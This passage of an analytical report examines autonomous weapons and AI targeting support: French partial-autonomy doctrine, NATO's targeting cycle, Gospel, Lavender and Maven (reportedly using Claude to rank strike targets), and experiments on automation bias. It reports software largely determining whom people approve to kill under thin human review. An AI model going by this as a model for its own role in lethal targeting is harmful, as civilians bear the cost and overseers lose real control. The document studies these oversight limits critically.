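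These requirements do not call for a weapon that picks its own target. If a later version did pick its own target, its battery would not last long enough for a three-day hunt across a province. A circle with a radius of five kilometres still covers about 79 square kilometres, not far from the larger area in the worked example, though half an hour would probably be too short to search it all.

Pendragon is more ambitious. The army and the ministry's agency for defence AI, AMIAD, run the project together and want a first robotic combat unit by 2027. The French Senate describes an experiment with about twenty ground and air vehicles that cooperate autonomously. According to the French Ministry of Defence's *Note aux rédactions*, 75 drones and ground robots would eventually coordinate to reach a military objective. The programme for a ministerial visit to AMIAD included a demonstration of automated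 identification and firing inside a flight cage, along with the pursuit of a drone.

AMIAD told the senators that it wants autonomous tactical reasoning, updated in real time, to direct the vehicles on the ground. It expects the software to eventually propose tactical options that are new to French doctrine. This resembles a general order that leaves the sub-goals to the machine, although the word "propose" suggests that an officer could still refuse. ANKASAM's *France to establish its first combat robot unit by summer 2027*, citing the magazine Le Point, adds that a small group of soldiers would coordinate the unit and that some robots could carry machine guns or heat-seeking missiles. If this second-hand account is right, the number of munitions would do little to limit mistakes, and a few people would have to supervise many machines.

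The trials are at an early stage. In January 2026 the army began a new phase at its Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan site with a hydrogen-powered ground vehicle. Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026) describes this phase as a test of autonomy, endurance and integration into a unit. The army is still writing the tactical doctrine for Pendragon, so there is no public account of how wide its frameworks will be or who will authorise its fire.

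Not every French robot raises the question. Furious, which the army showed at an arms fair in June 2026, maps its surroundings and follows infantry, according to Army Recognition's *France Advances Furious Ground Robot with Autonomous Mapping and Infantry Following Tests* (2026), but neither function selects a target. A seven-year agreement called DROIDE funds the underlying technology. According to Army Recognition's *DGA launches DROIDE program to accelerate deployment of ground robots* (2025), France wants to make more use of ground robots between 2030 and 2035. Malay Mail's *France wants combat-ready robots by 2040, early models tested in battlefield drills* (2025) reported that participants in an army trial in May 2025 expected battle-ready robots by 2040, but that the officer in charge of future combat hoped to have the first ground robots ready within three years.

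The table sets out who chooses what, as far as public sources establish it.

| System | What a person chooses | What the machine chooses | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | The target | The path | In service |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The target, on video | The final approach | In use in Ukraine |
| Harop without human approval | The area and type of target | The particular target, moment and place | In service |
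| Proteus | Apparently, when to fire | How to follow several drones at once | Interim system |
| Damocles | Probably the target | Not public | Deliveries since late 2025 |
| Pendragon | The objective | Tasks and movements; its authority to fire is not public | Trials |

Most of these machines leave, or seem to leave, the choice of target to a person. The French definition would permit them even if they chose targets themselves.

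### What keeps a framework tight

France has a serious reply to the worry about size, because the commander's order is not the only limit. The Defence Ethics Committee distinguishes a mission from a field of employment, the range of uses for which the ministry has qualified a weapon. A commander may change the mission, but any change to the field of employment must go through a regulated technical and operational process. In its 2025 opinion, available on Vie publique, the Committee added that systems with AI must be tested, verified and validated for defined use cases.

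These rules would stop a commander from naming every valley within range. If the ministry had qualified a munition only for open country in daylight, the commander could not widen the order to send it into a town at night. Developers would have measured its false-match rate in the kind of place where it would operate, and the Defence Ethics Committee wants the most thorough qualification for high-impact AI functions with little supervision. The ministry must also repeat its legal review if an innovation changes what the weapon does in a way that could cast doubt on the earlier opinion.

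The reply depends on the quality of the tests. AMIAD has a unit that assesses the risks of a whole weapon, not just its algorithm, including how people can supervise it and take back control. But AMIAD told the French Senate that non-deterministic algorithms, which may respond differently to the same situation, are difficult to test in conditions close enough to present combat. Companies complained that France has few test centres and that trials with jamming or armed systems are especially hard to arrange. One site they use does not allow drones to physically intercept one another.

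Test results can also go out of date. According to Le Gleut and colleagues, the enemy in Ukraine takes six weeks on average to counter a new technology. A false-match rate that engineers measured in spring may no longer hold in summer if the enemy has since changed its camouflage or started to move troops in civilian vans. France could repeat the tests more often, and the Committee wants checks at a frequency that suits the stakes, but more frequent testing would slow the rapid purchases that the senators recommend.

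Time limits are the simplest protection, and the French definition requires them. In the worked example, cutting the watch over the valley from three days to two hours reduces the expected false matches from 43 to 1.4. However, the Defence Ethics Committee expects long presence in an area to be one of the benefits of partial autonomy, and a weapon that stays longer will examine more civilian vehicles.

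If someone notices the first wrongful strike and deactivates the weapon, a launcher with fifty munitions does no more harm than a weapon with one. But this needs a working link and a person who can see what has happened, and the French guidelines do not require an emergency shutdown for every weapon. Pelliard notes that a good framework would let a normally remote-controlled drone continue autonomously when it loses its link. The people who launched it could then no longer stop it, and only its limits and software could prevent a wrongful strike.

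International humanitarian law may restrain commanders more than any of these measures. A commander who expected a search to destroy ten civilian vehicles by mistake would find it hard to show that the attack respected the rules on distinction and precautions. This is a strong reason to doubt that French commanders could lawfully order everything the definition allows. But the law applies in the same way to every weapon, so if it is what keeps the framework small, the distinction between full and partial autonomy adds little to it here.

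### Does France set a maximum size?

None of the French definitions, principles or guidelines discussed so far gives a maximum area, duration or number of strikes. The Defence Ethics Committee leaves the command to define the degree of control for each piece of equipment and each context. The seven-state outline of 2024 would require limits but let each state set them. Classified doctrine or rules of engagement may contain figures that would bind French soldiers, but outsiders could not use them to judge how tight the frameworks are.

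A good reason not to publish a single number is that a hundred square kilometres of open ocean may contain one fishing boat, while the same area of a city contains hundreds of thousands of people. A figure low enough for the city would make naval weapons useless, and raising it to suit the ocean would permit almost anything on land.

This is an argument against setting one number for all weapons. Governments face the same difficulty with speed limits, and they set different ones for motorways and residential streets. France could publish separate limits for open sea, open country and towns. It could instead limit the number of civilian objects that a weapon is likely to examine, which is closer to what causes the harm. Either approach would need estimates that armies do not always have, but a commander who cannot roughly estimate how many civilians are in an area has a weak basis for sending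 an autonomous weapon there.

The senators would probably resist. They recommend that France develop increasingly autonomous systems for defence, especially against drones, without adding many new norms, because rivals with fewer scruples might get ahead. Their concern is strongest for weapons that protect a base or a convoy from a swarm, where the defended area is small and a delay could be fatal. It is weaker for a long search over land, where a commander usually has time to look again. Under a rule that orders expire after two hours, the three-day watch over the valley would need 36 separate orders. If officers renewed them without checking, the expected number of false matches would hardly change. But an officer who noticed at the tenth renewal that refugees had started using the road could end the search then.

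## Where in the targeting cycle is the decision to use force made?

In a planned operation by a Western army, several people each make part of the decision to use force. Political leaders approve kinds of targets, analysts and lawyers turn these into a list, a commander approves the list, and someone else releases the weapon, often knowing little about what it will hit. The French distinction between full and partial autonomy applies to the weapon, which is used only near the end of this process. People may therefore have more control over an autonomous weapon than the label implies if they have already made the important judgements, and very little over a bomb they release by hand if software has made them.

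### The six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Before they begin, the North Atlantic Council, on which all member states sit, approves target sets, which are broad groups such as air defences or ground forces. The joint force commander and staff then work through the phases, which overlap and repeat in practice. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, shows where the rules of war apply in the cycle.

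| Phase | Who decides | What they decide | Rules most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The joint commander | What to achieve, against which approved target sets, within what limits | Distinction: the commander may plan to destroy only military objectives |
| 2. Target development | Analysts, then a validation board with legal advisers | Which particular objects are valid targets and which are off limits | Distinction; precautions in verifying targets and preferring those that endanger fewer civilians |
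| 3. Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists and planners | Which weapon suits each target, and how much civilian harm to expect | Precautions in the choice of weapon; the estimate needed for proportionality |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The joint commander | Which targets to attack, in what order, with which forces | Proportionality |
| 5. Planning and execution | Air, land or naval commanders, then crews | Timing, approach, last checks and release | Precautions, including the duty to cancel or suspend |
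| 6. Assessment | Analysts and commanders | Whether the strike worked, whom it harmed, whether to repeat it | Evidence for later decisions under all three rules |

Most target identification happens in phase 2. Analysts study how an enemy system works and what it depends on, which can take months. They then pick out particular objects, and the validation board assesses whether each one serves the commander's aims, whether the sources are credible and whether an attack would be lawful. An object that passes goes on the joint target list, but nobody may attack it until the commander moves it to a second, prioritised list, which counts as a formal order to engage.

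In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof (2018) cites a Pentagon intelligence specialist who said that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The figure is one official's impression, but it fits the amount of work in this phase.

People in the targeting cycle do not all apply the same test. Under the NATO text, if staff doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not. The United States entered a reservation to this sentence because, in its view, international law contains no such presumption. An American and a Belgian officer could therefore read the same file on a warehouse and reach different conclusions, even with no machine involved.

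### The shorter sequence

Crews and their controllers follow a shorter sequence inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They locate a possible target, establish its identity and exact position, and keep watching it. In the "target" step they check the law, the danger to civilians and their own forces, and the choice of weapon, and get any approval they still need. Then they strike and assess the result. NATO now adds an "exploit" step before "assess".

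The critical functions that most definitions of autonomous weapons mention are all in this short sequence. As Ekelhof points out, the debate about autonomous weapons has concentrated on it and paid little attention to the earlier phases. But neither sequence covers every use of force. The NATO procedures do not apply to close combat and do not limit self-defence, so a ship's crew under missile attack can switch Phalanx to automatic without going through a validation board.

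### A planned strike

Ekelhof describes a routine mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog. An F-16 pilot has to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a night of heavy rain and thick cloud.

By the time the pilot hears of the mission, the first four phases of the targeting cycle are complete. The joint commander has set the objective (phase 1). Intelligence staff have studied the compound, and lawyers and the commander have agreed that it is a lawful target (phase 2). Planners have chosen the bombs and judged the risk to civilians to be low if the crew follows certain precautions (phase 3). The commander has ordered the attack and assigned it to the air force (phase 4). The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather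 forecast.

In phase 5 the pilot goes through the short sequence, but few of the steps require judgement:

- **Find.** The pilot flies to a point from which the bomb can reach coordinates that are already in the aircraft's computer.
- **Fix.** The pilot would normally confirm the target's identity, but cannot see it through the cloud and relies on the planners and the aircraft's systems.
- **Track.** The compound does not move.
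- **Target.** The pilot loads the coordinates if nobody did so before take-off. Since the risk to civilians is low, the pilot often needs no further approval in the air.
- **Engage.** The computer indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates.
- **Assess.** The pilot can report little about the damage, so analysts have to collect evidence by other means (phase 6).

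The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the strike is legal. The organisation Article 36 has argued that pressing a button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any real sense. The ICRC post also presents the other view, that the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target and has been told enough to trust that the strike is lawful.

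The mission also has a weakness that critics usually attribute to autonomous weapons. If a family took shelter in the compound that evening, neither the pilot nor the bomb would detect them. Only someone else in the chain, perhaps an analyst watching another sensor, could call off the strike.

### A fleeting target

Suppose instead that the enemy has missile launchers mounted on trucks. The Council has approved missile forces as a target set, and the commander has declared launchers time-sensitive, which means they need a fast response and may justify a higher risk. That covers phase 1 and the beginning of phase 2, but nobody can finish phase 2, because nobody knows where any launcher is.

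A surveillance drone films a long truck leaving a barn. While the drone keeps the truck in view, analysts compare it with known launchers and establish its location. Staff look for an aircraft already in the air with a suitable weapon, estimate who else is near the road and consult a legal adviser. An officer with target engagement authority, the power to approve a particular attack, then approves or rejects the strike. NATO commanders can delegate this authority, depending on the target set, the weapon and the expected damage. If the officer approves, a pilot receives the coordinates and drops a bomb. The staff have done the work of phases 2 to 4 in minutes, within phase 5.

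The pilot may know even less than on the planned mission. The briefing before take-off may give only an area to patrol and a period of time. According to the ICRC post, when a target comes up, the controllers pass on only what the pilot needs to hit it, so the pilot may not know what kind of target it is or why it is to be destroyed.

An autonomous munition would change this second strike much more than the first. In the strike on the compound, it could take over the flying and the release, but people would still make most of the judgements because the planners have already chosen the building. If the army launched it to search the roads for launchers, it would carry out the whole sequence from "find" to "engage" by itself. Roorda notes that even a hurried attack on an unplanned target normally needs the approval of an engagement authority. With the munition, the officer would have to give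 that approval at launch, before anyone had seen the truck, the barn or the people on the road, and so with less information than after the target was found.

Roorda thinks people remain in control even so. Every attack has a point of no return, after which people can no longer influence its direct effects. A cruise missile that accepts new instructions in flight reaches this point when reprogramming is no longer feasible, while a platform that hunts tanks in a certain area reaches it at launch. Roorda calls the choice to pass this point the central decision, and wants whoever makes it to consider the situation at the time, how the weapon will behave, what might change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. A commander who remains unsure can shrink the area, shorten the mission or choose targets that do not resemble civilian objects. Roorda's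 account is close to the French idea of a mission framework, and is probably the best account of how people could control a weapon they cannot recall.

### Control spread over an organisation

Ekelhof concludes more broadly that many people make critical decisions at different times, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. This conclusion draws on such cases, on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, and on attendance at courses and exercises. It conflicts with the usual idea of meaningful human control, which assumes an operator, a weapon and one final decision. Target selection also runs through several phases and need not involve a weapon, although the debate treats it as something a weapon does. Ekelhof therefore describes control as distributed, and thinks we should ask how a military organisation ensures control over its targeting decisions,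 instead of whether the pilot controls the bomb.

Evidence about civilian casualties supports this. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, examined recent battlefield experience and concluded that focusing on the trigger pull would not adequately protect civilians. It recommended safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing. An earlier CNA study of American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Ekelhof quotes, found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just on the aircraft.

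If twenty people share a decision, each may assume that another has checked what matters. The pilot over the compound trusts the planners, who may be trusting a year-old photograph. Ekelhof accepts that a long chain is prone to mistakes, and that adding new technology carelessly could leave nobody accountable. Distributed control therefore describes how armies work, but does not by itself show that they have enough control. It also fits sudden self-defence badly, as Ekelhof recognises by leaving systems such as Phalanx out of the analysis. People control those systems only through the settings, the rules for switching the gun on and the sailor who can abort.

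The argument can be used for or against autonomous weapons. Suppose analysts study an enemy's air defences for three months and establish that radars of a certain type stand only on an empty stretch of coast. Lawyers review the plan, and a commander sends loitering munitions to that coast for one hour. No person approves the individual strikes, but people have judged nearly everything that matters. Now suppose software produces a list of houses, an officer approves each one after a glance, and a pilot releases each bomb manually. People have approved every strike, but the software has largely determined the targets.

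France would apply its guidelines on partially autonomous weapons, with their frameworks, tests and qualified functions, only to the first attack, because in the second the bomb has no decision-making autonomy and the software is not a weapon.

### Why France leaves the software out

The Defence Ethics Committee excluded decision-support systems from its 2021 opinion, even those that play a part in combat. It said they were likely to raise ethical questions, which it could study later, but it considered these separable from autonomy in weapons and saw no benefit in studying the two together. Its main reason was that such a system is not lethal in itself. The system may identify and classify targets, but it does so to bring about a human decision.

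The Committee's own definition of a weapon system makes this boundary hard to maintain. In the same opinion, it defines a weapon system as integrating "the full spectrum of identification, tracking, target-spotting, firing preparation, firing and guiding functions", and says that it may include sensors, data links, computers and software. A program that recognises tanks is therefore part of the weapon system if it passes its results to a missile, but falls outside the opinion's scope if it passes them to an officer. The distinction therefore depends on what the officer does with the results. Governments faced a similar difficulty when they considered how the 2026 Geneva definition should treat networks of sensors and weapons.

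The exclusion also weakens the French test for weapons. Under that test, a partially autonomous weapon is acceptable because a commander assesses the situation before assigning it a task. But the commander makes that assessment using maps, reports and lists of likely targets, which increasingly come from software. If the software has labelled a row of farm trucks as military transport, the commander can meet every requirement of the definition and still send the weapon to attack farmers.

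The Committee returned to such software in the opinion that the French Ministry of the Armed Forces published in 2025. The opinion's list of possible uses includes "targeting support, or even targeting", and it adds the same "or even" to decision support in planning and in combat. It does not explain where support ends and something more begins. Its examples are modest. For targeting, it suggests processing live data to make estimates of civilian harm more reliable and to improve the choice of weapon, both of which belong to phase 3. For combat, it describes DeMAIA, which draws a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres from an armoured vehicle so that the crew can watch them.

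This software is still subject to rules even though it falls outside the weapons definition. The Committee recommends a full legal review whenever the forces develop or integrate AI, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. It notes that some uses of AI could amount to methods of combat whose effects nobody can limit, which the law already prohibits. People must assess the risks and decide whether to accept them, and training must guard against relying too much on the results.

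However, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces opinion also recommends that the tool be robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" when commanders must decide fast and are mentally overloaded. This is sensible for a crew with seconds to react to incoming drones. But an overloaded commander is also least able to notice a wrong solution, so the human decision is weakest when the software has the most influence.

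### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known cases come from Israel's war in Gaza. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli army acknowledged it publicly in 2023 and said that it produces recommendations for an analyst, with the goal that they completely match what a person identifies. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that year that the army had once produced about fifty targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had generated a hundred a day during the eleven-day war of 2021.

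In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army reportedly allowed its broad use after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90 percent of the time. Some officers said they spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for one junior militant.

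The army denied the central claim, telling The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal conditions. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders have not been able to inspect the system. The two accounts differ on what the software does, and even more on how carefully people checked its results.

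If the officers are right, each approval could have involved very little review. At twenty seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks. An error rate of 10 percent over the whole list would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. This isn't an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

Software would have done most of phase 2 of the targeting cycle. A policy would have settled much of phase 4 in advance, since one ceiling on civilian deaths for a whole class of targets replaces much of the judgement about each strike. The crews who dropped the bombs could still have followed every procedure. If the army's account is right, analysts did the work of phase 2 and the software only brought their sources together. Both versions are equivalent under the French definitions, because neither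 involves a weapon that selects a target.

### Maven and the war with Iran

The American system Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to deal with too much video. Ekelhof reports that watching the feed from a single drone took at least three people, that the military could process only 10 to 15 percent of its footage, and that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Maven's first task was to label objects automatically. NATO forces had also run out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts derive targets by analysing whole enemy systems, and officials therefore hoped to automate that analysis next.

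An official of US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. The official stressed that people checked the results at every step. The command also tried out software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but the official said this software often did worse than people. So the software was useful in phase 2 but disappointing in phases 3 and 4. Bloomberg also reported that one targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which reduces the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

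Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven had come close to the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of some 2,000. This reduction matters for Ekelhof's argument, which relies on many people at many stages being able to notice a mistake. A cell of 20 has far fewer people to do so, even if the weapons are unchanged.

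The war with Iran involved the same methods on a larger scale. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026, and Central Command said it had hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post reported that Maven, using Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. His statement is compatible with the Post's report, because an officer who approves the first 200 targets on a ranked list makes the final decision on each, even though the ranking has largely determined which targets are approved.

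In the worst reported mistake of the war's first days, an American missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed scores of people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated target data. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. If that is right, the error occurred in phase 2, and no one caught it when the commander approved the strike or when the missile was launched. The mistake apparently did not require AI. Human approval can evidently miss errors in conventional target lists too, so rules on targeting would have to address more than AI.

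### The case for separate rules

France has good grounds for excluding software that informs people. A list of targets harms nobody until someone acts on it, and a person still authorises the force and remains answerable for it. The software that finds tanks in satellite images is often much the same as the software that finds damaged bridges, and a weapons treaty that covered every program a headquarters uses would be almost impossible to apply. It seems better to regulate such software separately from weapons.

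This is reasonable, and Ekelhof's argument doesn't require a single set of rules for both. But this view assumes that the officer could realistically refuse, which requires time, some information that doesn't come from the same software, and superiors who will accept a refusal. Experiments on how people supervise machines give reason to doubt that assumption, and an approval rate of 80 an hour makes these conditions hard to meet.

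Approval also covers only what the software presents. Ekelhof points out that a program that selects data for its operators also determines what they do not see, and so shapes their picture of the battlefield. An officer can reject a false match on the screen, but if the software omits a report that families have moved into the building, the officer will not know that anything is missing.

The arrangement may not last, either. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes SAGE, a computer network that coordinated American air defence from the late 1950s. At first it combined radar reports, showed operators which defences were within range, and left them to order an engagement. Later it could send updates to the "shooters" without a person in between. The updates were not orders to fire, but the change removed someone who might have noticed a mistake. A modern army could take the same step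 by changing its software, and its recommendation program would then become part of an autonomous weapon.

Finally, the defence assumes that someone will write the other rules. The French guidelines of 2025 are a start, but they only advise one country's forces. According to Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, recent discussions at the United Nations have added a new forum on military uses of AI. Governments can use it to settle how much time and independent evidence an officer must have before approving a target, which the French distinction between full and partial autonomy does not specify.

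## Does a person who approves a strike control it?

A person who approves a strike controls it only to the extent that they would have refused a wrong one. Experiments since the 1990s have found that people with an automated aid often act on its mistakes, even when they could see the right answer on the same screen. But people also reject good advice, and people without an aid make many mistakes too. These errors matter because politicians and officers, including Pribetich and the head of US Central Command, often cite human approval to assure people that humans are in control.

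### Two errors and their causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking independently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system, and they describe it in their subtitle as the downside of having a human in the loop.

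The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. Software might mark a farm truck as a missile launcher, and an officer approves the strike although the photograph plainly shows a truck. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the machine did not point it out. The software correctly finds a launcher but gives no warning about the school next to it, and the officer does not look for one. An approval procedure guards mainly against errors of commission, because it lets the officer refuse a recommendation but does not prompt the officer to look for things the software did not point out.

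Researchers have proposed several causes. People who are overworked or in a hurry can save effort or time by leaving a task to the machine. If the machine has a good record, its users learn that checking it is usually wasted effort. People may also feel less responsible for watching when they know that a machine or a colleague is watching too. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry, that soldiers will take less care to prevent mistakes if they can blame a machine for them. These causes are hard to separate in practice, because armies automate tasks where the workload is heavy and time is short, and they choose machines with good records.

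### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew a basic simulator on a desktop computer. They had to keep a moving circle in place with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said the map and gauges never were.

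The simulator produced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events, whereas students without it overlooked 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They could have avoided all these errors by looking at another part of the screen.

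Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained more on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly than they lost on the other twelve. So people can be bad at catching a machine's errors and still do better with the machine than without it.

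The experiment also gives some support to the idea of diffused responsibility. Students who said afterwards that the aid had let them off-load responsibility had made more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). The attitude may not have caused the errors, because relying on the aid may have led students to describe it that way.

### Redirecting a missile

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a task much closer to war. The US Navy was designing a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. If a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which missile to send to it.

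Sixty-four engineering students made this choice twice, using a paper table of missiles and targets. In one trial, the table also had symbols showing a computer algorithm's ranking of the three best missiles. The researchers gave half of the students intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

The students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but their answers were not significantly more accurate. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right. They also took no longer to decide when it was wrong, which suggests that they often did not stop to think when the recommendation conflicted with the intelligence.

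Cummings and Guerlain removed the ranking from their next prototype. The computer would still find the missiles that could reach the target, a laborious search with clear rules, but the operator would choose among them without a recommendation. They had also considered designs in which the computer acts once a person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto, but thought operators might accept a wrong choice in either case. Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop may therefore matter less than what the person knows before the recommendation arrives.

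In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues later studied how time pressure affected people acting as missile strike planners. When pressed for time, participants used the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategies.

### Identifying aircraft in a few seconds

These early experiments used small groups of students. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers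 randomised whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a modest background, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this is because people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot judge better when to rely on it.

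The measure of automation bias is crude because it counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. The rate was about three percentage points higher in the harder rounds, but participants in those rounds had both less time and a more obscured view, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time.

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the civilians in 18.2%.

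Both figures probably understate how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct answer. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to abandon. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but people who choose a military academy also differ from other students, and the surveys were three years apart.

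*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. In the first of its two experiments, 135 people took part in a simulated drone war. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot gave a random opinion, and the participants then decided whether to fire a missile.

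When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, little better than chance. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not model how the military identifies targets. Participants had only a brief memory to rely on and could check nothing, so it was reasonable for them to give weight to a robot that seemed competent. But an officer whose only evidence about a target is the recommendation would be in a similar position.

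### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest recent study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), suggests the opposite. It used a close replica of a real targeting decision-support system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgement. This aversion was strongest when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and evaluated them more thoughtfully.

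One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The researcher argues that people often claim without evidence that automation bias affects targeting, and that this assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom.

This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends. It is also hard to reconcile with Israeli officers telling journalists that they spent twenty seconds on each name from Lavender. The two may both be accurate, because soldiers in an experiment do not have a commander demanding more targets. The officers who spoke to journalists may also have been untypical.

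But comparing how reviewers respond to human and machine advice does not measure how many errors they catch. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers approve 80% of strikes recommended by an analyst and 65% of those recommended by a machine. They are averse to the machine's advice, but if they reject correct and mistaken recommendations at the same rate, they still approve 65% of its mistaken ones and reject 35% of its correct ones. Distrust protects civilians well only if reviewers reject mistaken recommendations more often than correct ones.

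Too much distrust of a system can also kill people, as when the crew of the Vincennes disregarded one that was right. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this figure overstates how often people rejected correct advice. It counts everyone who did not change their answer after correct advice, and from the number of trials, this must include many people who had already answered correctly and agreed with the AI.

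### From the laboratory to combat

Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate the bias. Students who need course credit and online workers who want to finish quickly have little reason to check anything. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on people who use AI advice and found that the results depended heavily on who took part. The four studies that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that suited their profession, and three other studies that did so found only weak evidence of it. But Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately.

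Other features of these studies probably make reviewers look better than they would be in a war. About half the advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong, and an army probably wouldn't keep software that bad. With a more reliable system, a reviewer might see dozens of correct recommendations before a wrong one. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more errors of this kind when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, while an officer may have to review targets for a whole shift, tired and under pressure from superiors.

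The laboratory percentages are therefore a poor guide to error rates in any headquarters. But both kinds of error were common enough in the laboratory, among enough kinds of people, that an army should measure how well its own reviewers perform instead of assuming that they catch mistakes.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air-defence system provides the best-documented case from a real war. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and killed three people. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what happened to the first, a Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March:

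1. The Tornado began its descent at about 18,000 feet. Its identification equipment, which should have answered radio queries with a coded reply, had a fault that the crew did not know about.
2. The Patriot's radar tracked the aircraft. The system compared its flight profile with stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and found a match.
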